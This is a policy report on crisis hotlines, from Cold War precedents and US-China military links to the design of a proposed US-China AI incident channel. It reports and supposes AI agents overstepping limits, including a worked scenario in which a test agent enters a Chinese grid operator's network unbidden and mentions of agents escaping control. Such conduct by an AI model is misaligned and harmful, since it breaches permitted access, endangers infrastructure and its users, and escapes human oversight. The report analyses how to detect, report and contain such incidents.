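|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow link, 1963 | Contact between leaders in an emergency | None; each leader decides | Free text in the sender's language | Terminals in Washington and Moscow that serve the two leaders | 19 messages between the leaders in June 1967; used in 11 known Cold War episodes |
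| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Prevent war by accident | Possible accidental or unauthorised detonation; warning-system alarms; certain missile launches | Six codes since 1977, with details to follow | Mainly the 1963 link | No published messages |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Prevent collisions and provocations | Planned dangerous activity, or an incident | Advance notices, reports through attachés, yearly review | The two navies | Fewer incidents by 1985; reviews interrupted at times, still held in 2017 |
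| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Carry the notifications that other agreements require | Set by each agreement; extra messages possible | Fixed formats | US State Department and Russian defence ministry | About 2,000 New START messages a year until 2022; 26 on cyber incidents in six years |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | Protect other countries from radiation | A release that could affect another country | Time, place and nature of the accident, then updates | National authorities and the IAEA | Japan reported in 2011; no state reported the 2017 ruthenium release |
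| UN cyber contact directory, 2024 | Help governments find each other after an incident | None | Any | Diplomatic and technical contacts in each participating state | In operation; little public evidence of use in a crisis |

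## How have the existing lines between Washington and Beijing performed?

The United States and China began building their own lines in 1998, 35 years after the first link between Washington and Moscow. They have since agreed on three telephone links and two sets of regular talks.

| Arrangement | Start | End points | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' link | April 1998 | The White House and the Chinese leadership in Beijing | Secure calls between the two presidents |
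| Maritime consultations | 1998 | US Indo-Pacific Command and the Chinese navy | Regular meetings on the safety of ships and aircraft |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008 | The Pentagon and China's defence ministry | Secure calls between defence chiefs and senior officers |
| Cyber line | Promised in September 2015 | US homeland security and justice departments; Chinese police and security ministries | Taking up cybercrime requests that have run into trouble |
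| Crisis communication working group | October 2020 | Defence officials and officers of both countries | Talks on how to communicate in a crisis |

### Calls by appointment

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used the leaders' link on 25 May 1998, less than a month after officials had signed the agreement. They talked for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China*. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) describes the link as a channel for consultation on political, security and economic issues, a broader purpose than that of the Washington-Moscow link, which was meant for emergencies.

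The militaries took another decade to get their own line. Cao (2008), in *Sino-US deal on military hotline inked*, quotes Chinese defence officials as saying the line would provide "instant contact", especially during emergencies. It was China's first direct military telephone link with any country, and Pentagon official David Sedney said the two sides had yet to work out when they would use it and for what, according to SpaceWar's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*.

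The US and Chinese militaries wrote rules for using the Defense Telephone Link in a crisis seven years after setting it up, and those rules do not provide instant contact. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), a side that wants a call normally gives 48 hours' notice in a written proposal that names the caller, the person called, the reason and a preferred time. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and it may refuse. In a crisis, the caller can skip the advance notice and either side can offer a substitute if the person requested is unavailable, but the 24-hour limit on replies still applies. The arrangement is voluntary.

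A written message on the Washington-Moscow link arrived even if no one in Moscow wanted to talk, whereas a telephone call connects only if someone is willing to answer.

The cyber hotline came out of President Barack Obama's meeting with Xi Jinping in September 2015. The two governments promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and set up the hotline to deal with problems with those requests rather than to warn of attacks. The ministers responsible last met under this arrangement in October 2017, when they promised to make full use of the hotline. Neither government is publicly known to have used it in a serious incident.

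### The collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3, a Navy aircraft that collects electronic signals, over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

Joseph Prueher, then the American ambassador, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026) that the Chinese foreign ministry was not taking the embassy's calls on the Sunday morning of the collision. Darryl Johnson, who worked on the crisis at the State Department in Washington, says in the ADST oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the ministry received Prueher at seven that evening, almost 12 hours after the collision. Prueher remembers the summons coming at about nine. Johnson later heard that most of China's senior leaders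 had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day.

The silence was probably due more to confusion than to hostility. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, learned at a seminar in Beijing several years after the collision that Hainan had sent up five reports, all different, including separate ones from the navy, the army, the governor and the senior party official. Chinese participants told him that their government hadn't worked out what to do.

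Beijing left the embassy's calls unanswered, and Washington chose not to use the leaders' link, which was almost three years old by then. President George W. Bush and his aides talked about using it on the first evening but thought a call premature, according to Digital Journal.

Once the diplomats met, they spent two days arguing over whose fault the collision was. Prueher and Secretary of State Colin Powell then agreed to drop the question and call the incident a collision. Beijing had not delegated the matter either, so the talks nearly stopped when Jiang left on a trip to Latin America. The crew went home after Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was sorry for the pilot's death and sorry that the airfield had not received the EP-3's distress call.

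Who is at the Chinese end of a line also matters. The foreign ministry told the Americans that they could see the crew on the second day, but the military did not let them in until late on the third. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the defence ministry. A civilian line for AI incidents could have the same problem if the agent belonged to the armed forces.

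Both governments had also warned each other before the collision, but neither changed what it was doing. A few weeks earlier, Blair had approved a message, delivered in Beijing, that Chinese pilots were flying dangerously close and somebody would get hurt. He could never establish whether it got beyond the officials who received it. Tang Jiaxuan, then China's foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Beijing had repeatedly demanded an end to American reconnaissance flights near its coast, and that Washington "turned a deaf ear".

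### A call that worked

The best-known success of the military contacts came in October 2020. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, later testified to the Senate that intelligence had suggested China feared an American attack. His Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, took his call, and Milley told him that no attack was coming.

The crisis communication working group had held its first meeting by video on 28 and 29 October, the two days before Milley's call. According to the Pentagon statement published by Defense-Aerospace (2020), the two sides agreed on the need for timely communication during a crisis and for a joint assessment afterwards.

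The call reassured a rival much as President Lyndon Johnson's message about the *Liberty* had in 1967. But it hurt Milley politically at home, where critics accused him of going behind the president's back. An American officer may therefore hesitate to make such a call too.

### What Beijing cut in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China claims the island and had warned her not to go. On 5 August its foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, three of them military. It cancelled:

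- talks between the two countries' theatre commanders, who run operations in a region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a yearly meeting of defence officials
- the maritime consultations

The other five suspended cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change.

Later accounts often describe a wider cut than the ministry announced. Breaking Defense wrote of a freeze on all military communications, and UA.News reports that Beijing suspended "the hotline". Neither the Defense Telephone Link nor the leaders' link was on the ministry's list, and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia that November. But the cut ended the meetings where naval officers discussed dangerous encounters, and the telephone link was useful only if China agreed to a call.

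### The balloon, February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. Washington said it was for surveillance, while Beijing called it a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Five days later, China's defence ministry said that by using force the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

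The 2015 rules allow a side to refuse a call, so China did not break them. A call would also have been more useful a week earlier. If the balloon really had gone astray, a message from Beijing before it reached Alaska might have limited the dispute, but none is publicly known.

### Why the calls go unanswered

American officials say that China refuses to talk when talking matters most. In *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks*, published by the U.S. Air Force, they say Beijing had denied or ignored their requests for contact. In May 2023 the Pentagon counted more than a dozen unsuccessful requests for talks between senior leaders since 2021, so the difficulty had begun before Pelosi's trip to Taiwan in August 2022.

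China has long suspended military contacts in response to US actions it opposes. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a report for the US Congress, records that China did so after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and again in January 2010. The Pentagon called this "continued politicization". Some American critics argued that US officials gave China's military leverage by showing how much they valued the contacts. Washington has done the same, though less often. It suspended contacts after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted them after the 2001 collision.

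Chinese analysts give two other explanations. One is that a crisis line encourages the behaviour that causes crises. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. If a phone call can defuse every near-collision, these operations become less risky and the United States has less reason to stop them. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then the defence minister, said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. China repeats the objection even when relations are good. Its military condemned "close-in reconnaissance" after friendly maritime talks in May 2026, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

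The logic holds only if the United States would hold back without a line, and there is little sign that it would. American flights continued through the freeze of 2022 and 2023. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. That is one side's count, but it suggests that the freeze did not make the area safer. After the 2001 collision, the United States paused its flights for a couple of months and then resumed them with fighters close by. Blair says that Chinese pilots were immediately more disciplined.

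Chinese opinion also varies. Shen Dingli, who was at Fudan University in Shanghai in 2001, told The Wire China that international law forbids neither reconnaissance in that area nor sending aircraft to observe it. He thinks the lesson of 2001 is to follow the rules. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, said in November 2026 that better hotlines would help keep the peace.

The other Chinese explanation is that lower officers cannot speak before the leadership has decided. Prueher saw this himself and said Chinese officials want "a pretty good game plan" before they start talking to anyone. An officer who answers a foreign call without instructions may say something his superiors later contradict, and he risks more by answering than by letting the phone ring.

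This account fits 2001 well, when the reports conflicted and the leaders were away. It cannot explain the cuts of 2022, which the leadership itself had decided on, and it doesn't fit the balloon case well, because China answered with a refusal. If officers are waiting for instructions, governments can authorise them in advance to pass on basic facts, but no procedure will help when a government has decided to use silence to show displeasure.

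### Contacts since November 2023

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on 15 November 2023 to resume military talks. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks met at the Pentagon in January 2024 for the first time since September 2021. Naval and air officers met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April for their first such working group since December 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). Austin spoke to China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, by video on 16 April.

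Contacts became less frequent again when Donald Trump returned to office and the trade war grew. The first working-level military meeting of his second term took place in April 2025 and the second that November, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. At the November meeting, the officers discussed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, much as American and Soviet officers did in their yearly reviews.

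On 31 October 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Dong met in Malaysia. Hegseth said they had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to The Watch. Their predecessors had already done so on paper in 2008. The new agreement suggests that neither man thought the existing line was enough. In July 2026 a senior Pentagon official, speaking at the Chinese embassy, described a "once-broken" channel under repair and said he wanted it to endure whatever happened between the two countries (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, Department of War, the Pentagon's name since 2025).

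Contact between theatre commanders took the longest to resume. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US Indo-Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin in Canada in late August 2026, ending a two-year gap at that level. Yang's command covers the Taiwan Strait, so he and Paparo are the officers most likely to need to talk to each other in an emergency.

Nearly all of these contacts have been scheduled meetings and calls. UA.News describes use of the restored channel as limited. Regular meetings let officers get to know their counterparts and agree on rules, but they don't test whether anyone would answer an unexpected call on a weekend.

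### The unfinished memorandum

In September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced the planned memorandum on military crisis communication alongside the AI incident channel, but the White House left the memorandum out of its list of the summit's results. The Chinese text did not say whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing links or define the events that should trigger a call, according to United Daily News, drawing on the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.

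Kan describes the Defense Telephone Link, an earlier hotline between the two countries, as a long-sought American goal, but this time the Chinese side proposed the agreement and has pressed for it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing the South China Morning Post's sources, reports that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. China's interest weakens the view that Beijing rejects crisis communication on principle, though it does not mean that China has dropped its objection to American operations. Xi also called for crisis communication mechanisms at his summit with Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

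The crisis communication working group discussed the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, but China's defence ministry counts it as the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The ministry's count is more credible because the Pentagon itself announced a first meeting in 2020. UA.News probably mistook the first meeting since the September announcement for the first ever.

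A principal director from the Pentagon's policy office and a Chinese senior colonel led the delegations. They discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly. Experts cited by Kommersant consider the group too junior for a major crisis and say the maritime consultations suit accidents between ships or aircraft but not a confrontation over Taiwan.

By early December the two militaries were still working on the text and making slow progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The clause to look for in the finished text is one that lets a commander use the line during an incident without first asking his capital. Without that clause, a Chinese officer who receives an urgent call could be in the same position as China's foreign ministry was in April 2001.

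## How could an AI incident line be built?

The military lines between Washington and Beijing are slow partly because the two governments wrote slow rules for them, such as requiring 48 hours' notice for an ordinary call. They can still choose better rules for the AI incident channel, since neither has said who will answer a message or what event should prompt one. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. A government will therefore send a warning only if it expects to benefit, which depends partly on how the channel is designed.

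The idea of such a line predates the agreement. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) suggested that the two countries look to the past for inspiration. Later proposals deal more closely with how AI systems fail.

### Two proposals from September 2026

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of how the two countries should use AI in national security. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, wrote the American view, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote the Chinese one. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since 2019. The dialogue helps inform official talks, but neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China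 security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Sisson is mainly concerned with who may start a cyberattack, and argues that only humans should be able to launch an AI-enabled attack on the other country's strategically important infrastructure or its nuclear command, control and communications systems, which carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Her rule addresses the danger that an autonomous system malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control, while the country under attack can't tell whether its rival gave the order. Humans could still launch such attacks.

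If both governments kept to this rule, a government that sent the message "no human ordered this" on an incident line would be admitting that its own safeguard had failed. But a victim that received no message might conclude that a human had ordered the attack, when in fact the other government had not yet noticed what its system was doing.

Jiang proposes red lines that would stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since two governments could use the same phrase to justify very different degrees of machine autonomy. He also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

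Jiang worries that automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate too quickly for people to step in. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over a hotline, a government could say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" may be the most useful of these messages, because a government can send it within minutes, before it knows the cause.

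However, no hotline can interrupt machines that attack each other within seconds, since people need minutes to write and read even a short message. The line helps only if something makes the machines wait for people, as Sisson's rule would for the most dangerous targets. Without such a rule, officials could use the hotline only to explain an attack after it had happened.

Jiang's line would connect the two militaries. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the agents belonged to a private company, so a Pentagon officer would have had nothing to report until the company contacted the military.

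### Who answers

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialised safety groups have most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. Every candidate for the line therefore lacks some of the expertise or authority it would need.

| End point | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents | They can stop a retaliation | Aides must wake and brief them, and they can't judge technical claims |
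| Militaries | They have staff on duty at all hours and secure links | A company's accident arrives looking like a military event, and Beijing has cut military contacts in past disputes |
| Cyber agencies | They know how to trace a break-in | A request for logs can look like spying |
| AI safety institutes | They understand the models and know the developers | They have little authority in a crisis and few staff to answer at night |

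DGA Group analyst Paul Triolo expects the line to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Xiao would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a formal crisis mechanism.

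More elaborate plans add regular talks to the line. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model these talks on the two navies' maritime consultations. They propose a coordinating group with subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity experts and company representatives, on both the civilian and the military side. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that strays.

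*US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop drafted with an AI model, would put Bessent and He in charge and give much of the technical work to the White House science office. The two sides would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland. This would keep senior officials involved, but other staff would still have to answer the line at any hour.

A duty desk in each capital, staffed around the clock, could combine these arrangements. It would keep a list of whom to contact for each kind of incident, and the officer on duty would not need a president's authority or an engineer's knowledge. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants working-level officials to discuss AI in nuclear operations, and those officials could be on the list for the most serious incidents.

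The governments would still have to decide where to put the desk, and they assign responsibility for AI differently. According to The Straits Times, China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it would be a natural partner for the Chinese foreign ministry. But American diplomats learned in 2001 that the ministry could not speak for the Chinese military.

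### When to send a message

A trigger is useful only if the sender can recognise it from its own country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This would keep the number of messages low. But a developer in California could see only that its agent had entered a network, and might learn from the news that patients in a Chinese hospital were affected.

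Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a message is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A developer can check its own logs for such access without estimating any damage. But this trigger would produce more messages than one based on damage. If agents escape as often as California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges, officials would soon read the messages less carefully.

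Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* mentions a warning whenever an autonomous system does something the other side could misread as an attack. This comes closest to the line's purpose. But an officer would have to guess how a rival will interpret an event, and one who fears guessing wrong will wait. The same article suggests warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. These could help both countries, but a government that sent one might have to reveal how it was watching networks in a third country.

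Jiang's list of protected sectors offers a compromise. The governments could require a message whenever an AI agent acting without human direction enters the network of an energy company, bank, hospital or military body in the other country, even if it does no harm. The sender could decide whether to report anything else. Neither side would have to hand over a list of sensitive sites, because the agreement would name only categories.

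Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An incident line suits accidents much better than attacks. After an attack by criminals, the government of the country they worked from may know no more than the victim. Its message would amount to a denial, which a guilty government would also send.

Triolo has also suggested a broader crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects including biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, think this is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase of talks.

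### What to write

A government that finds an AI agent in its power grid will want to know who ran the agent, whether a person told it to enter, and whether it is still active. The government's engineers will need times and network addresses to find the agent's traces. The message should also state what the sender does not know and when it will write again.

A fixed form for these facts is quick to fill in, and both sides can translate it in advance. Its lack of nuance may be an advantage. In 2001 a dispute over blame for the collision held up talks between American and Chinese diplomats, so the form should leave out fault. Free text can explain an unusual case, but every sentence needs approval and translation. The governments could use the form for the first message and free text for later ones. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China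 AI 'hotline'* (2026), said the two countries need to share information "as threats evolve", which would take more than one message.

A full record of the agent's steps would help the receiver by showing exactly how the agent got in, but it might also reveal how the company builds its agents. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The first message could therefore contain only what the victim needs to find the agent and shut it out.

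Intelligence agencies may raise the most serious objection. A warning prompts the receiver to search its network, and Chinese engineers looking for a runaway agent might find something American spies had planted. Since 2023, Washington has publicly accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American infrastructure networks, so Chinese agencies would have the same worry. If these agencies can delay a warning while they consider what a search might uncover, warnings will be slowest to reach the most sensitive networks.

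### Whether the receiver must reply

Chinese officials prefer not to speak before their leaders have settled on a response, and Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies warns that this may take days or longer, according to The Straits Times. If she is right, a rule requiring a full answer within an hour would fail in the first crisis, and the missed deadline would look hostile.

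An acknowledgement requires much less. The duty officer confirms that someone has received and read the message, and takes no position on its contents. Chinese leaders could authorise this once, when they sign the agreement, so no officer would need to consult them at night. The sender would know that its warning had reached a person, which Washington could not be sure of in the first hours after the 2001 collision.

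The governments could then set a later deadline for a reply on the substance and accept "still under investigation" as an answer. A deadline makes it harder to use silence as a punishment. But a government that wants to keep that option has a reason not to sign, so Washington may be able to get only the acknowledgement at first.

The line also needs to carry questions, because a victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does. The two governments could agree that each must answer when the other asks, "Is this yours?" However, asking tells the other side what the victim has detected.

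### Proving who sent it

A forged warning could do great harm. A hacker who convinced Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into the Chinese power grid might get the grid's operators to shut parts of it down. AI systems can now imitate voices and write fluent official prose, so a familiar voice or official wording is weak evidence that a warning is real.

A dedicated circuit with its own encryption gives the strongest protection, but the two governments would have to install and maintain it. Digital signatures are cheaper. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching key that need not be secret. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. The method works over ordinary networks, but anyone who stole the secret key could send convincing false warnings. The receiving officer could also confirm the message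 by calling back on a second route, which would take a few minutes.

An AI incident may also affect the ordinary communication networks. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs a project called CATALINK to build a global communications system that keeps working when parts of it fail and would help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. For an AI incident, this would mean a link that doesn't depend on the telephone and internet companies whose equipment an agent might have broken into.

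Each rival would hesitate to install such equipment if the other had built it, because it could contain a listening device. They could reduce that suspicion by publishing the design and letting each side's engineers build and inspect their own units. Unlike the bilateral channel, a global system could also carry reports of incidents like Australia's. But each additional government with the equipment would add a place where a key could be stolen.

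### Testing the line

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, published by the same institute, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The institute had already tried to start one unofficially. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe quiet talks in Shanghai and Beijing in which they tested frameworks and looked for common ground on loss of control. Steve Kelly is a retired FBI agent who has served twice on the National Security Council staff.

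The time difference is another reason for the governments to practise. In winter Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so nine to five in Washington is ten at night to six in the morning in Beijing. If both desks kept office hours, they would never be open at the same time. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. With a translator beside each operator, each capital would need about ten people, a small expense for either government.

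An hourly automatic test would detect a broken cable, but it wouldn't show whether the duty officer could reach a minister on a Sunday. Testing that would require drills in which one desk sends a practice notice at an awkward hour and both sides record how long it takes to reach someone with the power to act. Each notice would need to be clearly labelled as a drill, since a training tape caused a false alarm of a Soviet attack in 1979. Beijing and the Pentagon might also each object to letting the other side measure their reaction times.

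Godek and Elmgren want the two sides to exchange information routinely and to review each incident afterwards, which would give the desks routine messages to handle. Regular meetings can stray from their purpose, though. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues. The staff who test the line could avoid this by keeping to technical matters and leaving complaints to the dialogue.

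### From the company to the government

Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could agree on a threshold for warning each other. The deadlines that today's reporting laws set for developers are too long for this purpose.

A government could set a one-hour legal deadline for a company's first call to the duty desk. Companies would then call before they understood what had happened, so the desk would have to tolerate false alarms. Companies would also want a promise that prosecutors could not use the first call against them. That promise would make calls faster but deprive victims of a piece of evidence. A voluntary arrangement, with a telephone number and a named contact at each large developer, would need no new law but would fail with the company that had the most to hide.

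The developer could also warn the victim directly. If the victim ran critical infrastructure in China, it would have to report a serious incident to the Chinese authorities within an hour, so this might be the quickest route. But an American company's email to a Chinese power company could easily end up in a neglected mailbox, as an OpenAI email did in Australia. And if the email reached Beijing, Chinese officials might wonder why Washington had said nothing.

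### A test that reaches a Chinese power grid

Suppose both governments have duty desks staffed around the clock, a fixed form for the first message, and an agreed trigger that covers energy networks. On a Tuesday in January, an agent under test at an American company enters a Chinese grid operator's network without being told to. The times in this example are invented, and the company notices the problem much sooner than OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

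| Washington, Tuesday | Beijing, Wednesday | Event | Minutes since the previous American step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 03:00 | The agent enters the grid operator's network | – |
| 14:25 | 03:25 | The company's monitoring software raises an alarm | 25 |
| 14:32 | 03:32 | An engineer stops the agent | 7 |
| 15:05 | 04:05 | The company's staff work out who owns the network | 33 |
| 15:35 | 04:35 | The Chinese operator, whose night shift found traces of an intruder at 03:40, reports them to the authorities | – |
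| 15:40 | 04:40 | The company, after talking to its lawyers, calls the American duty desk | 35 |
| 15:55 | 04:55 | The desk checks the logs and confirms that the incident meets the trigger | 15 |
| 16:35 | 05:35 | A senior official consults the intelligence agencies and approves a message | 40 |
| 16:42 | 05:42 | The message reaches Beijing | 7 |
| 16:50 | 05:50 | The Chinese desk acknowledges it | – |
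| 20:30 | 09:30 | Beijing replies on the substance | – |

The American message might read:

> This is a first report. At 03:00 Beijing time today, an AI agent under test at a private American company entered a computer network in China without permission. We believe the network belongs to a grid operator. The company reports that no person told the agent to enter, and that it stopped the agent at 03:32. No US government body took part in the test. We do not yet know whether the agent changed anything, and the incident is still under investigation. We have attached a list of the addresses the agent used. Please acknowledge. We will write again by 07:45 Beijing time.

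The message takes 162 minutes to arrive, and only the last seven come after the senior official approves it. The lawyers and the official together take 75 of those minutes. Both delays come from people deciding whether they are allowed to speak, and the company and the government could settle that in advance. If the company's engineers could call as soon as they knew whose network it was, and the duty officer could send a first report without asking anyone, each of those steps might take five minutes. The message would then arrive at 04:37, two minutes after the Chinese authorities heard from the operator.

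The search for the network's owner takes 33 minutes, and a broader trigger could shorten it. The company can usually tell from an address within moments which country a network is in, so a rule that covered any network in China would let it call at about 14:40. But the governments would then have to handle many messages about unimportant websites.

In Beijing, the duty officer sends the list of addresses to the grid operator's engineers, who can check it against their own records. If the intruder's activity ended at 03:32, they have good reason to think that the Americans could control the agent, though they can't check whether a person gave the order. If they find activity after 03:32, the message still helps, because they then know that either the agent left something running or somebody else is in the network. Some of the wording could cause trouble. "Still under investigation" could sound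 evasive, and "a private American company" would reassure nobody if the company also worked for the Pentagon.

The acknowledgement takes eight minutes because the officer needs no permission to send it, so the sender knows that somebody has received its explanation before the reply arrives. The reply takes almost four hours, and could take days if Freeman is right. It might confirm that the activity has stopped, ask for the agent's records, and ask whether the agent reached any other Chinese networks.

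### The same night without a line

Nothing changes until 16:35 on Tuesday in Washington, when the senior official approves a warning. Someone then has to decide whom to call. The State Department tells the Chinese embassy, which cables Beijing, where it is not yet six in the morning. The foreign ministry reads the cable when its staff arrive and passes it to the authorities responsible for energy and network security, who see it at about 11:00. The Pentagon could ask for a call on the Defense Telephone Link instead, but China could decline it, as it did after the balloon incident in 2023.

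| Version of the night | Chinese authorities learn of the intruder | They read an American explanation | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with standing permission to send | 04:35 | 04:37 | 2 minutes |
| Line with approval for each message | 04:35 | 05:42 | 67 minutes |
| No line | 04:35 | About 11:00 | 6 hours 25 minutes |

During those six and a half hours, Chinese officials would know only that an intruder got into the power grid and that the trail leads to the United States. They might cut off part of the network as a precaution and cause a blackout themselves. They might also order their own hackers to find out what is happening inside the American company. In that case, the company would see a Chinese intrusion that evening and report it, and Washington would also be trying to explain an attack.

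The most likely result is still an angry protest, because governments put up with a lot of spying on their networks without fighting over it. The danger would be far greater during a confrontation over Taiwan, when each side would be watching for signs of an attack and an intruder in the power grid would look like one.

The company's alarm might also fail to go off. Neither government would then know of the intrusion until the Chinese operator reported it at 04:35. A line that carried only warnings would go unused that night, but if it also carried questions, Beijing could ask at 05:00 whether an American agent was responsible. The American desk could telephone the few companies that run such tests, and each could search its logs for the addresses Beijing had sent. An hour later, Washington might be able to say only that it had ordered no such operation and that the companies were still looking.

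## Can the line work without trust or shared definitions?

The American warning in the power-grid example depended on a trigger that both governments understood the same way, and they have not agreed on one. If they understood it differently, one government would stay silent while the other expected a warning, and the second might take the silence as a sign of guilt.

### Two glossaries

Scholars from both countries have documented part of this gap. In the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), each team wrote its own glossary to show the other exactly what it meant by each term. The American definitions are in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese ones began with Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). These definitions are the scholars'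 own and bind neither government.

Work on shared definitions has been slow. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two teams proposed 20 AI risk terms at a February 2025 meeting in Munich and both defined nine of them. That October, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the dialogue still had no glossary that both sides accepted. The Chinese team defined "loss of control", the term that matters most for an incident line, only in December 2025, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The American definition apparently followed in January 2026.

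| Term | American scholars | Chinese scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned system | A machine that performs missions with no human operator aboard | Almost the same words |
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it | Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable"; an unacceptable one has at least five features, including that nobody can stop it once it is active |
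| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have tested weapons and proper training | A person confirms at critical points, such as before a strike |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and step in |

The two teams could agree on what a machine did and still disagree on whether people had lost control of it. Suppose an agent starts attacking the wrong computer and an engineer switches it off within seconds. The Chinese definition counts this as loss of control because the agent was not doing what people intended. The American definition does not, because the engineer was still in charge. If the trigger for a message were "loss of control", Beijing would expect one that Washington saw no reason to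 send.

The Chinese definition is also broader in another way. It draws on a Chinese AI safety framework that lists extremists learning from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as an example of lost control over knowledge. Americans would normally call that misuse.

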